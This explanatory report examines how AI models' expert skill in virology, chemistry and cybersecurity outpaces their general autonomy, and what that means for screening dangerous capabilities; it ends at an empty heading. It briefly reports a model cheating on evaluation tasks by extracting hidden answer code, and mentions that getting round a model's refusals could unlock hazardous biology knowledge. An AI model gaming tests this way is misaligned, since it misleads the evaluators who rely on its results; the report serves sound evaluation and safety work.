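# AI models with expert domain skill and weaker general autonomy, and what they mean for screening dangerous capabilities

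## What are domain expertise and general agentic competence, and how is each measured?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve faster at some tasks than at others. A model may answer questions in a specialist field as well as people who trained in it for years, yet fail at a computer task that a professional would finish in a day. *Domain expertise* is performance on tasks from one specialist field, compared with people trained in that field. *General agentic competence* is the ability to finish many kinds of multi-step tasks without human help. On such tasks, the model works as an "agent", running commands, reading the results and choosing the next step itself.

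OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was stronger in domain expertise than in general agentic competence. It outscored most of the virologists who took a test on troubleshooting laboratory experiments. But when it worked alone on computer tasks that would take a skilled person 121 minutes, it succeeded only about half the time, according to a table published in January 2026 by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. METR calls this task length the model's *time horizon*.

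The gap matters when evaluators decide which models to test for dangerous capabilities, because some expert knowledge could help a person make a biological weapon or break into a network. By general ability, o3 was a middling assistant, but its virology score was reason to examine it at once.

### Questions, tasks and people

Most of the evidence comes from question sets, from autonomous tasks, or from studies of people who use a model.

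A question set is the cheapest of these methods. Testers write problems in one field, give them to specialists under fixed conditions and to the model, and compare the scores. But whoever wrote each question has already noticed that something was wrong, picked out the relevant facts, and put them in a form that has a definite answer, so the model doesn't have to. A high score is therefore good evidence that the model has the knowledge and can reason with it, but weaker evidence that it would find the same fault during a long experiment, among many irrelevant observations. If the questions were in the model's training data, some of the score may also reflect memorization.

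In an autonomous task, the model is given a goal and a computer. It may take hundreds of steps, and a mistake at the tenth can spoil everything after it, so these tasks reveal weaknesses in planning and error recovery that question-and-answer tests miss. Usually a program checks the final result, which keeps scoring consistent but limits which tasks testers can use. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of what its tasks lack: none involves coordinating or competing with other agents, few require the model to conserve a scarce resource, and very few penalise a mistake.

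Autonomous tasks can also belong to a single field, as a computer-security challenge does, so a test's format and its field are separate. The o3 comparison varies both by comparing virology questions with software tasks, so some of the contrast may come from the format alone.

In uplift studies, researchers randomly assign participants to attempt a task either with a model or with only other resources, such as the internet. The difference between the groups' results is the model's *uplift*. This is the most relevant measure for misuse, because a person with bad intentions would supply the hands, equipment and persistence that the model lacks. However, uplift studies are slow and expensive. Researchers have to substitute a harmless task for the dangerous one, their results apply to the sort of people they recruited, and newer models may have overtaken the one they studied by the time they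 publish. Uplift also can't be calculated from a time horizon alone. According to a METR note on the limits of time horizons, converting one into a speed-up for researchers would require data on how long people spend prompting the model, waiting for it, checking its output and writing parts by hand.

All these results also depend on *elicitation*, the effort testers make to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. When METR ran o3 on the same tasks in two software frameworks, it measured a horizon of 94 minutes in one and 78 in the other. On a larger set of tasks, the two horizons were almost the same (116 and 119 minutes), so the framework's effect was not large there. But a careless setup can make any model look weaker than it is.

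### How the time horizon works

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current figures, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task that METR predicts the model will complete with a given probability, usually 50%. METR measures task length by how long the task takes a human expert.

METR needs human times first. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and computer security, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it mostly falls back on expert estimates. The long end of the scale rests mainly on these: the January 2026 suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. The model then attempts every task several times, each attempt counts as a pass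 or a fail, and METR fits a curve to the results:

log-odds of success = β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

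Take a model with a horizon of 100 minutes and a β of 0.6. On a 100-minute task the bracket is zero, the odds are even, and the chance of success is 50%. A 20-minute task is five times shorter, which is about 2.32 halvings; 0.6 times 2.32 is 1.39, and log-odds of 1.39 mean odds of four to one, or 80%. The curve is symmetrical, so on a task of 500 minutes the same model has a 20% chance. (The formulas in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) imply natural logarithms in the bracket too. The same curve then has a β of about 0.87, and the horizon does not change.)

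People who quote horizons tend to forget how shallow such a slope is. This imaginary model fails one in five 20-minute tasks, yet completes one in five tasks that would take a person more than a working day. In real results, the kind of task also matters a good deal, even among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of a little over two hours by METR's earlier estimate. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

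The horizon measures how hard a task a model can complete, expressed as the time a person would need, not how long the model can work unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The person in the comparison is new to the project, like a freelance contractor on the first day, because METR's tasks require little background. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

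### From one hour to a work week

Horizons have grown so fast that calling one "short" is meaningless without giving the date and the model. In the table below, the values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's January 2026 list. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), which took it from METR's website.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
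|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 101 minutes | 58 to 170 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

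In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and noted that its suite could not measure reliably above 16 hours.

The January values are slightly too high for the newest models on that list. On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. An extra term had made every curve slightly too shallow, which overstated the time horizons of the strongest models. The correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20% and changed those for older models less. The figure for Opus 4.6 already includes it.

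Even the corrected numbers are uncertain. When METR excluded publicly available tasks, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from just under 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model does very well. The horizon also dropped, to 9 hours, when METR refitted the curve as though Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Without failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve fell more steeply and crossed 50% success at a shorter task length. METR judges that the choice of tasks matters more than any of this, often changing the result by a factor of two in either direction. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and the rise from one hour to many is far too large for these errors to explain.

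Cheating has since become a separate problem for measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) began measuring OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit bugs in the test or use forbidden methods. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had run in the same basic setup.

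METR's next large update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is two steps removed from METR, so it is best taken as an order of magnitude.

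### How general is "general"?

The tasks used for all these figures come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, so the time horizon could fairly be described as a measure of domain expertise in computing. It is called general by convention, based on a guess that the skills needed for long software tasks, such as keeping track of a plan or noticing that an approach has failed, carry over to other work. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work, and does not claim that the number of hours measured on these tasks applies to other kinds.

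Witkin goes much further and argues that we can learn almost nothing of substance from the benchmark about whether models will replace workers or threaten anyone. That seems too strong, at least if the benchmark is used only to rank models by how well they handle long computer tasks. His criticism that the tasks are unrealistic has held up better. In the November update, METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which its staff then graded. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, says that staff found none of the designs useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". Those two statements are hard to reconcile, but according to either one, the models were weaker at designing evaluations than at coding.

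OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work support the same conclusion. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published that same month, estimates that the company's agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own in October, up from 23% in March. A model with a work-week horizon and the slope in the example above would finish about 90% of tasks of that length if they resembled METR's, so evidently either OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's or its agents have a much shorter horizon. Success rates also varied widely by job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

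The subtitle of OpenAI's post, "The jagged frontier", comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. They gave GPT-4 to some consultants at Boston Consulting Group and withheld it from others, which makes the experiment an uplift study in the sense above. On eighteen tasks inside the frontier, the consultants with GPT-4 did more work, faster and better. On one task chosen to lie outside it, they were 19 percentage points less likely than the others to reach the right answer. The frontier is "jagged" because tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides of it. A model has an uneven, or jagged, capability profile when its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs markedly from the human one. A person who can diagnose a failed virology experiment can nearly always keep a two-day project on track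 too, but this has to be checked for a model.

### Screening in two stages

The inference matters because testing for dangerous capabilities takes a lot of resources. A *domain test* evaluates one dangerous capability, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattack. It may need scarce specialists, secure computers and, for an uplift study, months of work with participants. To reduce this work, testers can first apply a *general screen*, which measures every model on one general metric that takes little work to run. They then run domain tests only on the models that pass a set level.

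The saving depends on the assumption that no model becomes dangerous in one field before it is capable enough in general to pass the screen. If the assumption fails, a model can have a dangerous capability and never reach the test that would find it. This is a *miss*, and it may stay hidden until somebody misuses the model. The opposite error, running the full set of tests on a harmless model, wastes money and time.

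Imprecision in the metric can also change which models a screen selects. Suppose a screen sends a model to domain tests only if its horizon on METR's scale is at least three hours. GPT-5 would have skipped the tests with its horizon of 138 minutes on METR's original suite, but taken them with its horizon of 214 minutes on the enlarged suite of January 2026, although the model had not changed. Measuring a horizon also takes METR about a thousand runs and at least one to two weeks, and METR does not attempt it for every model. After its May 2026 update, METR's page still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as models without a horizon, so a screen that relied on its published figures could not have been applied to them.

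## How well do models answer expert questions in virology and chemistry?

Models seem to have become expert in virology before they became broadly capable, a pattern that a screen for general capability would miss. Most of the evidence for this pattern comes from one test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2025 to measure how well a model can help with practical laboratory work. Most of the team worked at SecureBio, an organization that tries to prevent pandemics, or at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. When an experiment fails, a virologist has to interpret an ambiguous result, often by eye, and decide what to change. Textbooks leave out much of the knowledge this takes, so virologists learn it from colleagues.

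According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists wrote more than 500 questions about problems from their own experiments. Each had at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was just under six years. Other specialists reviewed and edited the questions without knowing who had written them. People outside the field then tried to answer the questions using web search, and the team removed those they solved. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 include an image and 101 are text only. They cover methods that someone could misuse and closely related ones. The team left out general molecular biology and a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous.

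A VCT question can take several forms. SecureBio recommends the strictest, in which a list of statements follows each question and the person or model must select every true statement and no false ones. A single wrong judgement loses the mark, and the lists in SecureBio's tests of this kind have four to ten statements (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026).

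To get a human score, SecureBio asked virologists which methods were among their strongest and gave each of them questions on those methods. Nobody answered a question they had written or reviewed, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025). Zhang and colleagues report that the experts who set the human baselines for VCT and related tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use the internet and any other resource except language models and colleagues.

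The Center for AI Safety's *An Expert Virology Benchmark* reports that virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. It also reports that all but one of the leading models in that first round beat the average expert.

The scoring exaggerates the gap between these percentages, because a respondent earns the mark only by judging every statement in a question correctly. If a question has five statements, and someone judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others, they earn the mark with probability p⁵. The virologists' score of 22.1% then corresponds to a p of about 0.74, and the model's 43.8% to about 0.85. This is only an illustration, since real judgements aren't independent and the lists vary in length. But it shows that a model with twice a virologist's score could be making roughly four errors for every seven of the virologist's,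 which is still a clear lead.

The format lowers the models' scores too. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, note that models score lower on it than when they choose one answer from a list or write an answer freely. An easier format would therefore raise both sides' scores, and could narrow or widen the gap.

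The time limit is a more serious problem for the claim that models are better than virologists. Virologists don't normally solve problems in half an hour, alone with a browser. A virologist writing for SecureBio remembers taking pictures of cells and gels to several colleagues during his PhD, some of whom had spent many years on variations of one technique. A virologist with a day to spend and two colleagues to ask would presumably score higher than 22.1%, and one offered a bonus for a correct answer might too. An expert working alone may still be the right comparison for judging misuse, because someone planning to hurt people can't easily ask colleagues for help.

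### What it means to beat 94% of virologists

The result that people quote most often is that o3 outperformed 94% of the experts. For each virologist, SecureBio compared that person's score with o3's score on the same questions, and o3 came out ahead in 94% of cases. (AI Frontiers gives 95%.)

The 94% figure is o3's rank against virologists, not its accuracy, and o3 got more than half of the test wrong. The rank doesn't show the margins, since a virologist whom o3 beat by one question counts as much as one whom it beat by ten. It also compares o3 only with the people who took part. If the entry requirement was the same for them as for the question writers, a year of graduate research was enough to count as an expert.

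Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the weaker models, scored 33.6%, about one and a half times the virologists' average of 22.1%, but it outperformed only 75% of them. About a quarter did at least as well as the model on their own sets of questions. The virologists' scores evidently vary widely, with some far above the average, and a laboratory that could choose its adviser would choose one of the high scorers.

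The answer key records what a few virologists agreed on after review, so a low score means that an expert often disagreed with this small group about at least one statement on the list. Some of those disagreements will be errors, but others may be defensible views about a messy experiment, so the scores don't show that virologists are wrong about their own work four times out of five. SecureBio was surprised by how poorly individuals predicted the consensus and how well models predicted it. It thinks models do well because they have absorbed scraps of advice from papers, patents and online forums, and so work a little like a poll of hundreds of specialists.

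If that is right, o3 is better than most virologists at giving the answers that virologists collectively agree on. That is a weaker claim than saying o3 is a better virologist, but I don't expect the difference to reassure anyone who worries about misuse, because methods that most specialists agree on usually work.

SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the answer key, and asked how to measure progress once experts are no longer a reliable standard. Ho and Berg also think the questions are near the limit of what experts can agree on, but they consider it implausible that half the key could be wrong after so much review.

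### Virology scores up to mid-2026

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on SecureBio's test. Because SecureBio finished the test later, the model had been public for more than a year before anyone measured its expert-level performance.

Scores have since risen, but not very quickly. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure below comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, and is less certain than SecureBio's own measurements.

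| Model | Released or tested | VCT score | Experts outperformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average virologist | | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | early 2025 | 37.6% | 81% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% |

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 over a week in April 2026 and found that it outscored every virologist who had taken the same virology test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so before. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* later found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 60% on a related molecular biology test and 68% on World Class Biology, a set of written-answer questions that only a handful of specialists worldwide could be expected to answer.

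Scores rose by about ten points in the fourteen months between o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In roughly the same period, the longest time horizon on METR's list rose from two hours to at least 16 hours. Points and hours are different units, so the two rates of growth can't be compared. A model outscored the typical virologist a year before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with a time horizon of one hour, and most of the growth in time horizons came later.

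Ho and Berg noticed that Anthropic's model card for Claude 4 called VCT saturated because models had exceeded the expert baseline. A test is normally called saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates good models from better ones. At 54%, scores on VCT still have plenty of room to rise, so a developer who treats the expert baseline as the top of the scale loses a useful measurement.

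### Biology beyond virology

*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) compared 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025 on eight biology benchmarks, running each benchmark ten times to reduce the effect of chance. On the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), the best score rose more than fourfold over the period, and o3 scored about twice as high as the experts.

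Several models also matched or outperformed experts on three other question sets. These were the biology part of GPQA, a collection of very hard science questions; the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which has multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge; and CloningScenarios, a set of DNA assembly problems from LAB-Bench, a benchmark by the research organization FutureHouse.

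Justen also found that, contrary to what he expected, prompting models to reason step by step made little difference to their scores. The built-in extended reasoning of o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually did raise scores. On some older benchmarks, including PubMedQA and the biology parts of MMLU and WMDP, scores stopped rising well short of 100%. Justen suspects this is partly because of mistakes in the questions or answers, which may cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong.

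A high score is more informative on some of these benchmarks than on others. Ho and Berg think many WMDP questions look like items from a science quiz. ProtocolQA, another part of LAB-Bench, tests whether models can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols, but Ho and Berg object that a person with bad intentions could simply look up the correct protocol. They consider VCT much more informative than either because it covers practical knowledge that isn't easy to find.

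Going by the figures in AI Frontiers, the profile was uneven even within biology in April 2025:

| Test | Model | Model's score | Experts' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP | o1 | about 87% | 60% |
| VCT | o3 | 43.8% | 22.1% |
| ProtocolQA | o3 | 78% | 79% |
| BioLP-bench | o4-mini | 34% | 38% |

BioLP-bench also tests whether a model can find faults in laboratory protocols. o3 beat nearly all virologists at troubleshooting in their own specialties but only matched biologists on ordinary protocols, a combination that would be unusual in a person. The results aren't directly comparable, because each test has different experts and a different format. Still, a tester who had looked only at the two protocol benchmarks would have underestimated o3's skill in virology.

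### Chemistry

The best-known comparison of models with chemists is ChemBench, which Adrian Mirza and colleagues published in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. They collected more than 2,700 questions, tested leading models on them, and recruited chemists for comparison. On average, the best models outperformed the best chemists in the study, but they struggled with some basic tasks and were overconfident.

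The overconfidence is a calibration problem. When a well-calibrated adviser claims to be 80% sure, they are right about 80% of the time, so the listener knows when to check. If a model sounds equally sure of its good and bad answers, a trained chemist may still catch the bad ones, but a beginner probably won't. An average score doesn't measure this, so a model with expert-level scores could be much less useful to a novice than an expert would be.

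Models also improved abruptly at working with molecular structures. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a benchmark of 816 organic chemistry questions. Models had to write their own short answers without using outside tools. Models without extended reasoning got 3% to 7% right. The reasoning models o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 got 50% to 57% at their highest settings, and more reasoning helped on every type of task. Reasoning models could, for instance, turn a molecule written as a string of characters into its systematic chemical name. These scores compare models only with one another, so they don't show whether a chemist would do better. But a non-reasoning model's score would have been a poor guide to the performance of the reasoning models that followed.

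The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared AI models with PhD-level specialists on chemistry and biology questions. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. AISI wrote a private set of more than 280 questions for each subject, covering experiment design, laboratory techniques, the output of scientific software and general knowledge. Models and people answer in their own words. The specialists scored 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

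At the start of 2024, a model beat the biologists for the first time. By late 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than them. That 60% is relative to the experts' score, not percentage points, so it works out at about 61% of the marks. For chemistry, AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* is inconsistent. Its heading says that models have far surpassed PhD-level expertise in both subjects, but the text underneath says this only of biology and describes chemistry as "fast catching up". I take this to mean that models have a smaller lead in chemistry, though the text doesn't give a figure.

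On AISI's questions about experiments that have gone wrong, the experts scored 44% in biology and 38% in chemistry. A model first outscored them in mid-2024. Every leading model that AISI now tests does so, and the best scores almost 90% higher than they did. AISI's questions are open-ended, with no list of statements to choose from, so VCT's multiple-answer scoring can't fully explain why models beat specialists on that test. One weakness of AISI's scores is that language models do the grading, and AISI is still working on how to validate it.

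Models had more trouble with pictures. AISI also wrote questions about photographs of the kind a beginner might take in a laboratory, such as bacterial colonies in a dish or the reading on an instrument. Until recently, the models' advice was far worse than that of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory, and they first outperformed experts only in mid-2025. Yet about two thirds of VCT questions include an image, and Gemini 1.5 Pro had passed the median virologist on that test in early 2024. Perhaps the text of a VCT question contains enough information for a model to do well without seeing much in the picture, whereas a beginner's photograph comes with little explanation. If so, part of the models' early lead in virology depended on experts having already described the problem.

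AISI also measured long tasks, so we can use its results to compare expert skill with general agentic competence. In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 5% of its software tasks that take a person at least an hour. A few months later, a model beat biology PhDs on written questions. By mid-2025, success on the software tasks had passed 40%. AISI pools results from many unnamed models, so we can't check whether the model that beat the PhDs also scored low on the software tasks, but the two trends fit the order of events in the VCT scores.

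### Leaked questions and the rest of the job

Models may have memorized some of the answers to the biology tests. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, participants answered benchmark questions with and without models, and a few found questions from LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a broad collection of expert questions, posted in full online. Developers could have collected such questions by accident when gathering training data from the web.

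VCT is less exposed to leaks because SecureBio has not published its answers, although TakeOverBench, citing Anthropic, reports that the major AI companies share the test through an industry body. AISI keeps its question sets private, and models outperform specialists on those too, so leaks are unlikely to explain much of the overall result. They could still explain some of the scores on public sets such as WMDP or GPQA.

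A harder objection is that answering questions is only part of a virologist's or chemist's work. Bryce Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, concedes in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that VCT measures only single-turn conversations. The test leaves out spotting the problem, which the question writer has already done, as well as acting on the advice, seeing what happens and coming back with a better question.

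SecureBio agrees that asking a question as detailed as those in VCT already takes some expertise. But it argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a person to the point where they get stuck, and that VCT covers the problems virologists think people can't get past without experienced help. That seems right about knowledge, but it may not hold for hands-on skill. Ho and Berg name the need for such skill as one of the main reasons some specialists doubt that language models add much to the danger, though Ho and Berg suspect these specialists overrate it somewhat. Written tests can't settle how much hands-on skill matters, so researchers have begun running laboratory trials with novices.

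People using a model also don't always get the full benefit of its knowledge. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. The novices evidently failed to elicit the models' best answers or rejected correct ones.

SecureBio has started to test models on agentic biology tasks, which they carry out at a computer, for example by writing code for a laboratory robot. The version of GPT-5.5 it tested beat the median specialist on these tasks, although it sometimes made basic mistakes, such as submitting a badly indented script. AISI saw a more serious failure in 2025, when it had models design plasmids, small rings of DNA used in genetic engineering. The models could find the pieces in online databases but often put them together in the wrong order. In both cases the models' knowledge of biology was better than their execution, though by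 2026 the gap looked small on tasks of this size.

Longer conversations have also revealed weaknesses that a score would not. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours with the GPT-5.5 versions. They were impressed by the experiments the models proposed, some of which closely resembled a study not yet published. But the later version drew an unsupported conclusion from a paper and kept defending it until someone pointed out the error. SecureBio wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help but still needed human input because of its limited judgement and perspective.

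Ho and Berg therefore think a model that does badly on these tests probably adds little to the danger, while one that does well might add a lot or very little. In June 2025, they concluded that the existing tests didn't strongly show that models could enable amateurs to build biological weapons. But they thought Anthropic still had good reason to strengthen its safeguards for Claude Opus 4, because nobody could rule out that possibility.

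This lopsidedness makes screening easier, because a quick set of questions could clear the weak models and send the strong ones on to full domain tests. The screen works only if a low score means that the model doesn't know the answers, and refusals can also lower a score. On SecureBio's test of questions about high-risk human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the time. On the few questions it did answer, which may have been the easier ones, it scored higher than the GPT-5.5 version did on nearly the whole test. If a tester had counted refusals as wrong answers, Opus 4 would have ranked near the bottom, but someone who got around its refusals might have had access to one of the most knowledgeable models of its time.

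## How does skill at cyber challenges compare with skill at long tasks?

Computer security allows a cleaner comparison than virology questions and software tasks do, because testers can stay within one field and vary mainly the length of the task. Tasks range from a puzzle that takes an expert half an hour to a simulated attack on a company network that takes several days.

### Capture-the-flag competitions

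Most of the evidence on short tasks comes from capture-the-flag (CTF) competitions. The organizers build a deliberate weakness into a program, website or encrypted message and hide a string of characters, the "flag", behind it. A team that exploits the weakness can read the flag and submit it for points. Competitors know that a weakness exists, they can tell when they have finished, and nobody is trying to stop them. An experienced player who recognizes the type of puzzle may solve it in well under an hour.

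In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) of Palisade Research describe two contests from March 2025 that they opened to AI agents. In the first, which lasted 48 hours, four of the seven agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best agent finished in the top 5% of 403 registered teams. Most of those teams solved nothing, however, and among the 158 that solved at least one challenge, the agent was in the top 13%. The organizers had also made things easy by choosing only challenges that ran on the competitor's own computer.

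The second contest, Cyber Apocalypse, was harder for the agents because about two thirds of its challenges involved working with another machine. The best agent solved 20 of 62, which put it in the top 10% of about 8,000 registered teams. Petrov and Volkov calculated a 50% time horizon from the same contest of about one hour of a typical participant's effort, the same as METR's figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mostly non-security tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon can still rank high against people, since most CTF players don't solve many challenges that take longer than that either.

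Human solving times can overstate how long a task takes, as a later Palisade experiment shows. Reworr, Petrov and Volkov (2025), in *GPT-5 at CTFs*, entered GPT-5 in three competitions. In one of the hardest of the year, it came 25th of 368 teams, between the teams ranked third and seventh in the world. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve one challenge that only 8% of teams solved, while the successful human teams took a median of nearly six hours. But the human times were measured from when the organizers published the challenge, so they included hours spent on other puzzles or asleep. The fastest team needed 25 minutes, so this may have been a short task for a specialist who began at once.

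The researchers also gave GPT-5 some help by pasting challenges into ChatGPT and sometimes pasting back the error message when an answer failed. They thought models still needed human guidance to combine individual exploits into a complete operation.

Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven cyber competitions in 2025, including an invitation-only event for technology companies. Claude solved 13 of the 30 challenges there in the first hour and climbed to fourth place. Once the easy challenges ran out, it solved only two more over the next two days and fell to 39th. In two of the most difficult contests it solved nothing, although about 70% of the teams in one of them also solved nothing.

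Some of the failures had little to do with security. In one network-defense contest, a server showed an aquarium animation to anyone who logged in. The text pictures of fish filled Claude's working memory, the software summarized them for a fresh copy of the model, and the new copy had no record that it was supposed to be logging in. A person with Claude's knowledge of security would be very unlikely to lose a contest because of an animation. In another contest, Claude drifted after many hours into vaguely philosophical musing instead of working.

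By early 2026, agents were doing much better against people. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that the strongest of 12 agent configurations would have placed second among the top ten human teams in a live competition, for about $96 in model fees. It also found that challenges that were hard for people were not necessarily hard for agents, and vice versa. This is a problem for any measure that judges a task's difficulty by how long it takes people.

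The research organization RAND was similarly surprised by an AI agent's performance on a set of CTF challenges. Its earlier uplift study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI help on them, and participants almost never solved the harder ones. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, RAND gave the same challenges to Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6. With little guidance, the agent solved every one in under an hour.

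### The 32-step attack

A CTF challenge tests one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion involves many steps across several machines. To test models on this kind of attack, AISI built *cyber ranges*, simulated networks with planted weaknesses. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

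A long chain is demanding partly because every step is another chance to fail. If a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time and any failure ends the run, it will finish all 32 steps in 0.9³² of its attempts, or about 3%. To finish 30% of its attempts, it would need to succeed at about 96% of steps, and to finish 60%, a little over 98%. Real runs are more forgiving because a model can try again, and the steps are not equally hard. But a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that rarely finishes into one that often does, even if its knowledge of security has barely changed.

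The table gives the results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026).

| Model | Published | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | April 2026 | 22 of 32 | 3 of 10 |
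| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | | 6 of 10 |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done that before.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank models with similar scores. If two equally good models completed nine of their 20 combined attempts, chance alone would split those successes at least as unevenly as six to three more than a third of the time. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview is more convincing because the newer one improved on both ranges.

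Opus 4.6 did worse than its general horizon would suggest. METR put that horizon at about 12 hours, which, with a slope β of 0.6, implies nearly a 40% chance of completing a 20-hour task. A few complete attacks out of ten would not have been surprising, but Opus 4.6 completed none. Both METR's figure and AISI's 20-hour estimate are very uncertain, so this is only weak evidence that long attacks are harder for models than long software tasks.

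Models with downloadable weights give better evidence that short and long security tasks measure different things. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results for two such models on both kinds of task. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks at all four levels of difficulty, but on the long task, a cyber range, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, a weaker model, on the range. A tester who relied on the short tasks would have overestimated both models' ability to carry out a whole attack.

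It's still unclear why the models fell short. AISI points out that a model may stall because it lacks the security skill for a particular step or because it can't sustain a long plan, and the record of its progress doesn't show which. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then got stuck, which could have happened for either reason.

Finishing a range is also easier than attacking a well-run company, because AISI's ranges have no defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. More recent tests suggest that defenses still matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the security-testing company Irregular, describes the first model that OpenAI (2026) placed at the Critical level of cyber capability. GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious weaknesses in a variety of targets, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

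### Time horizons in cyber

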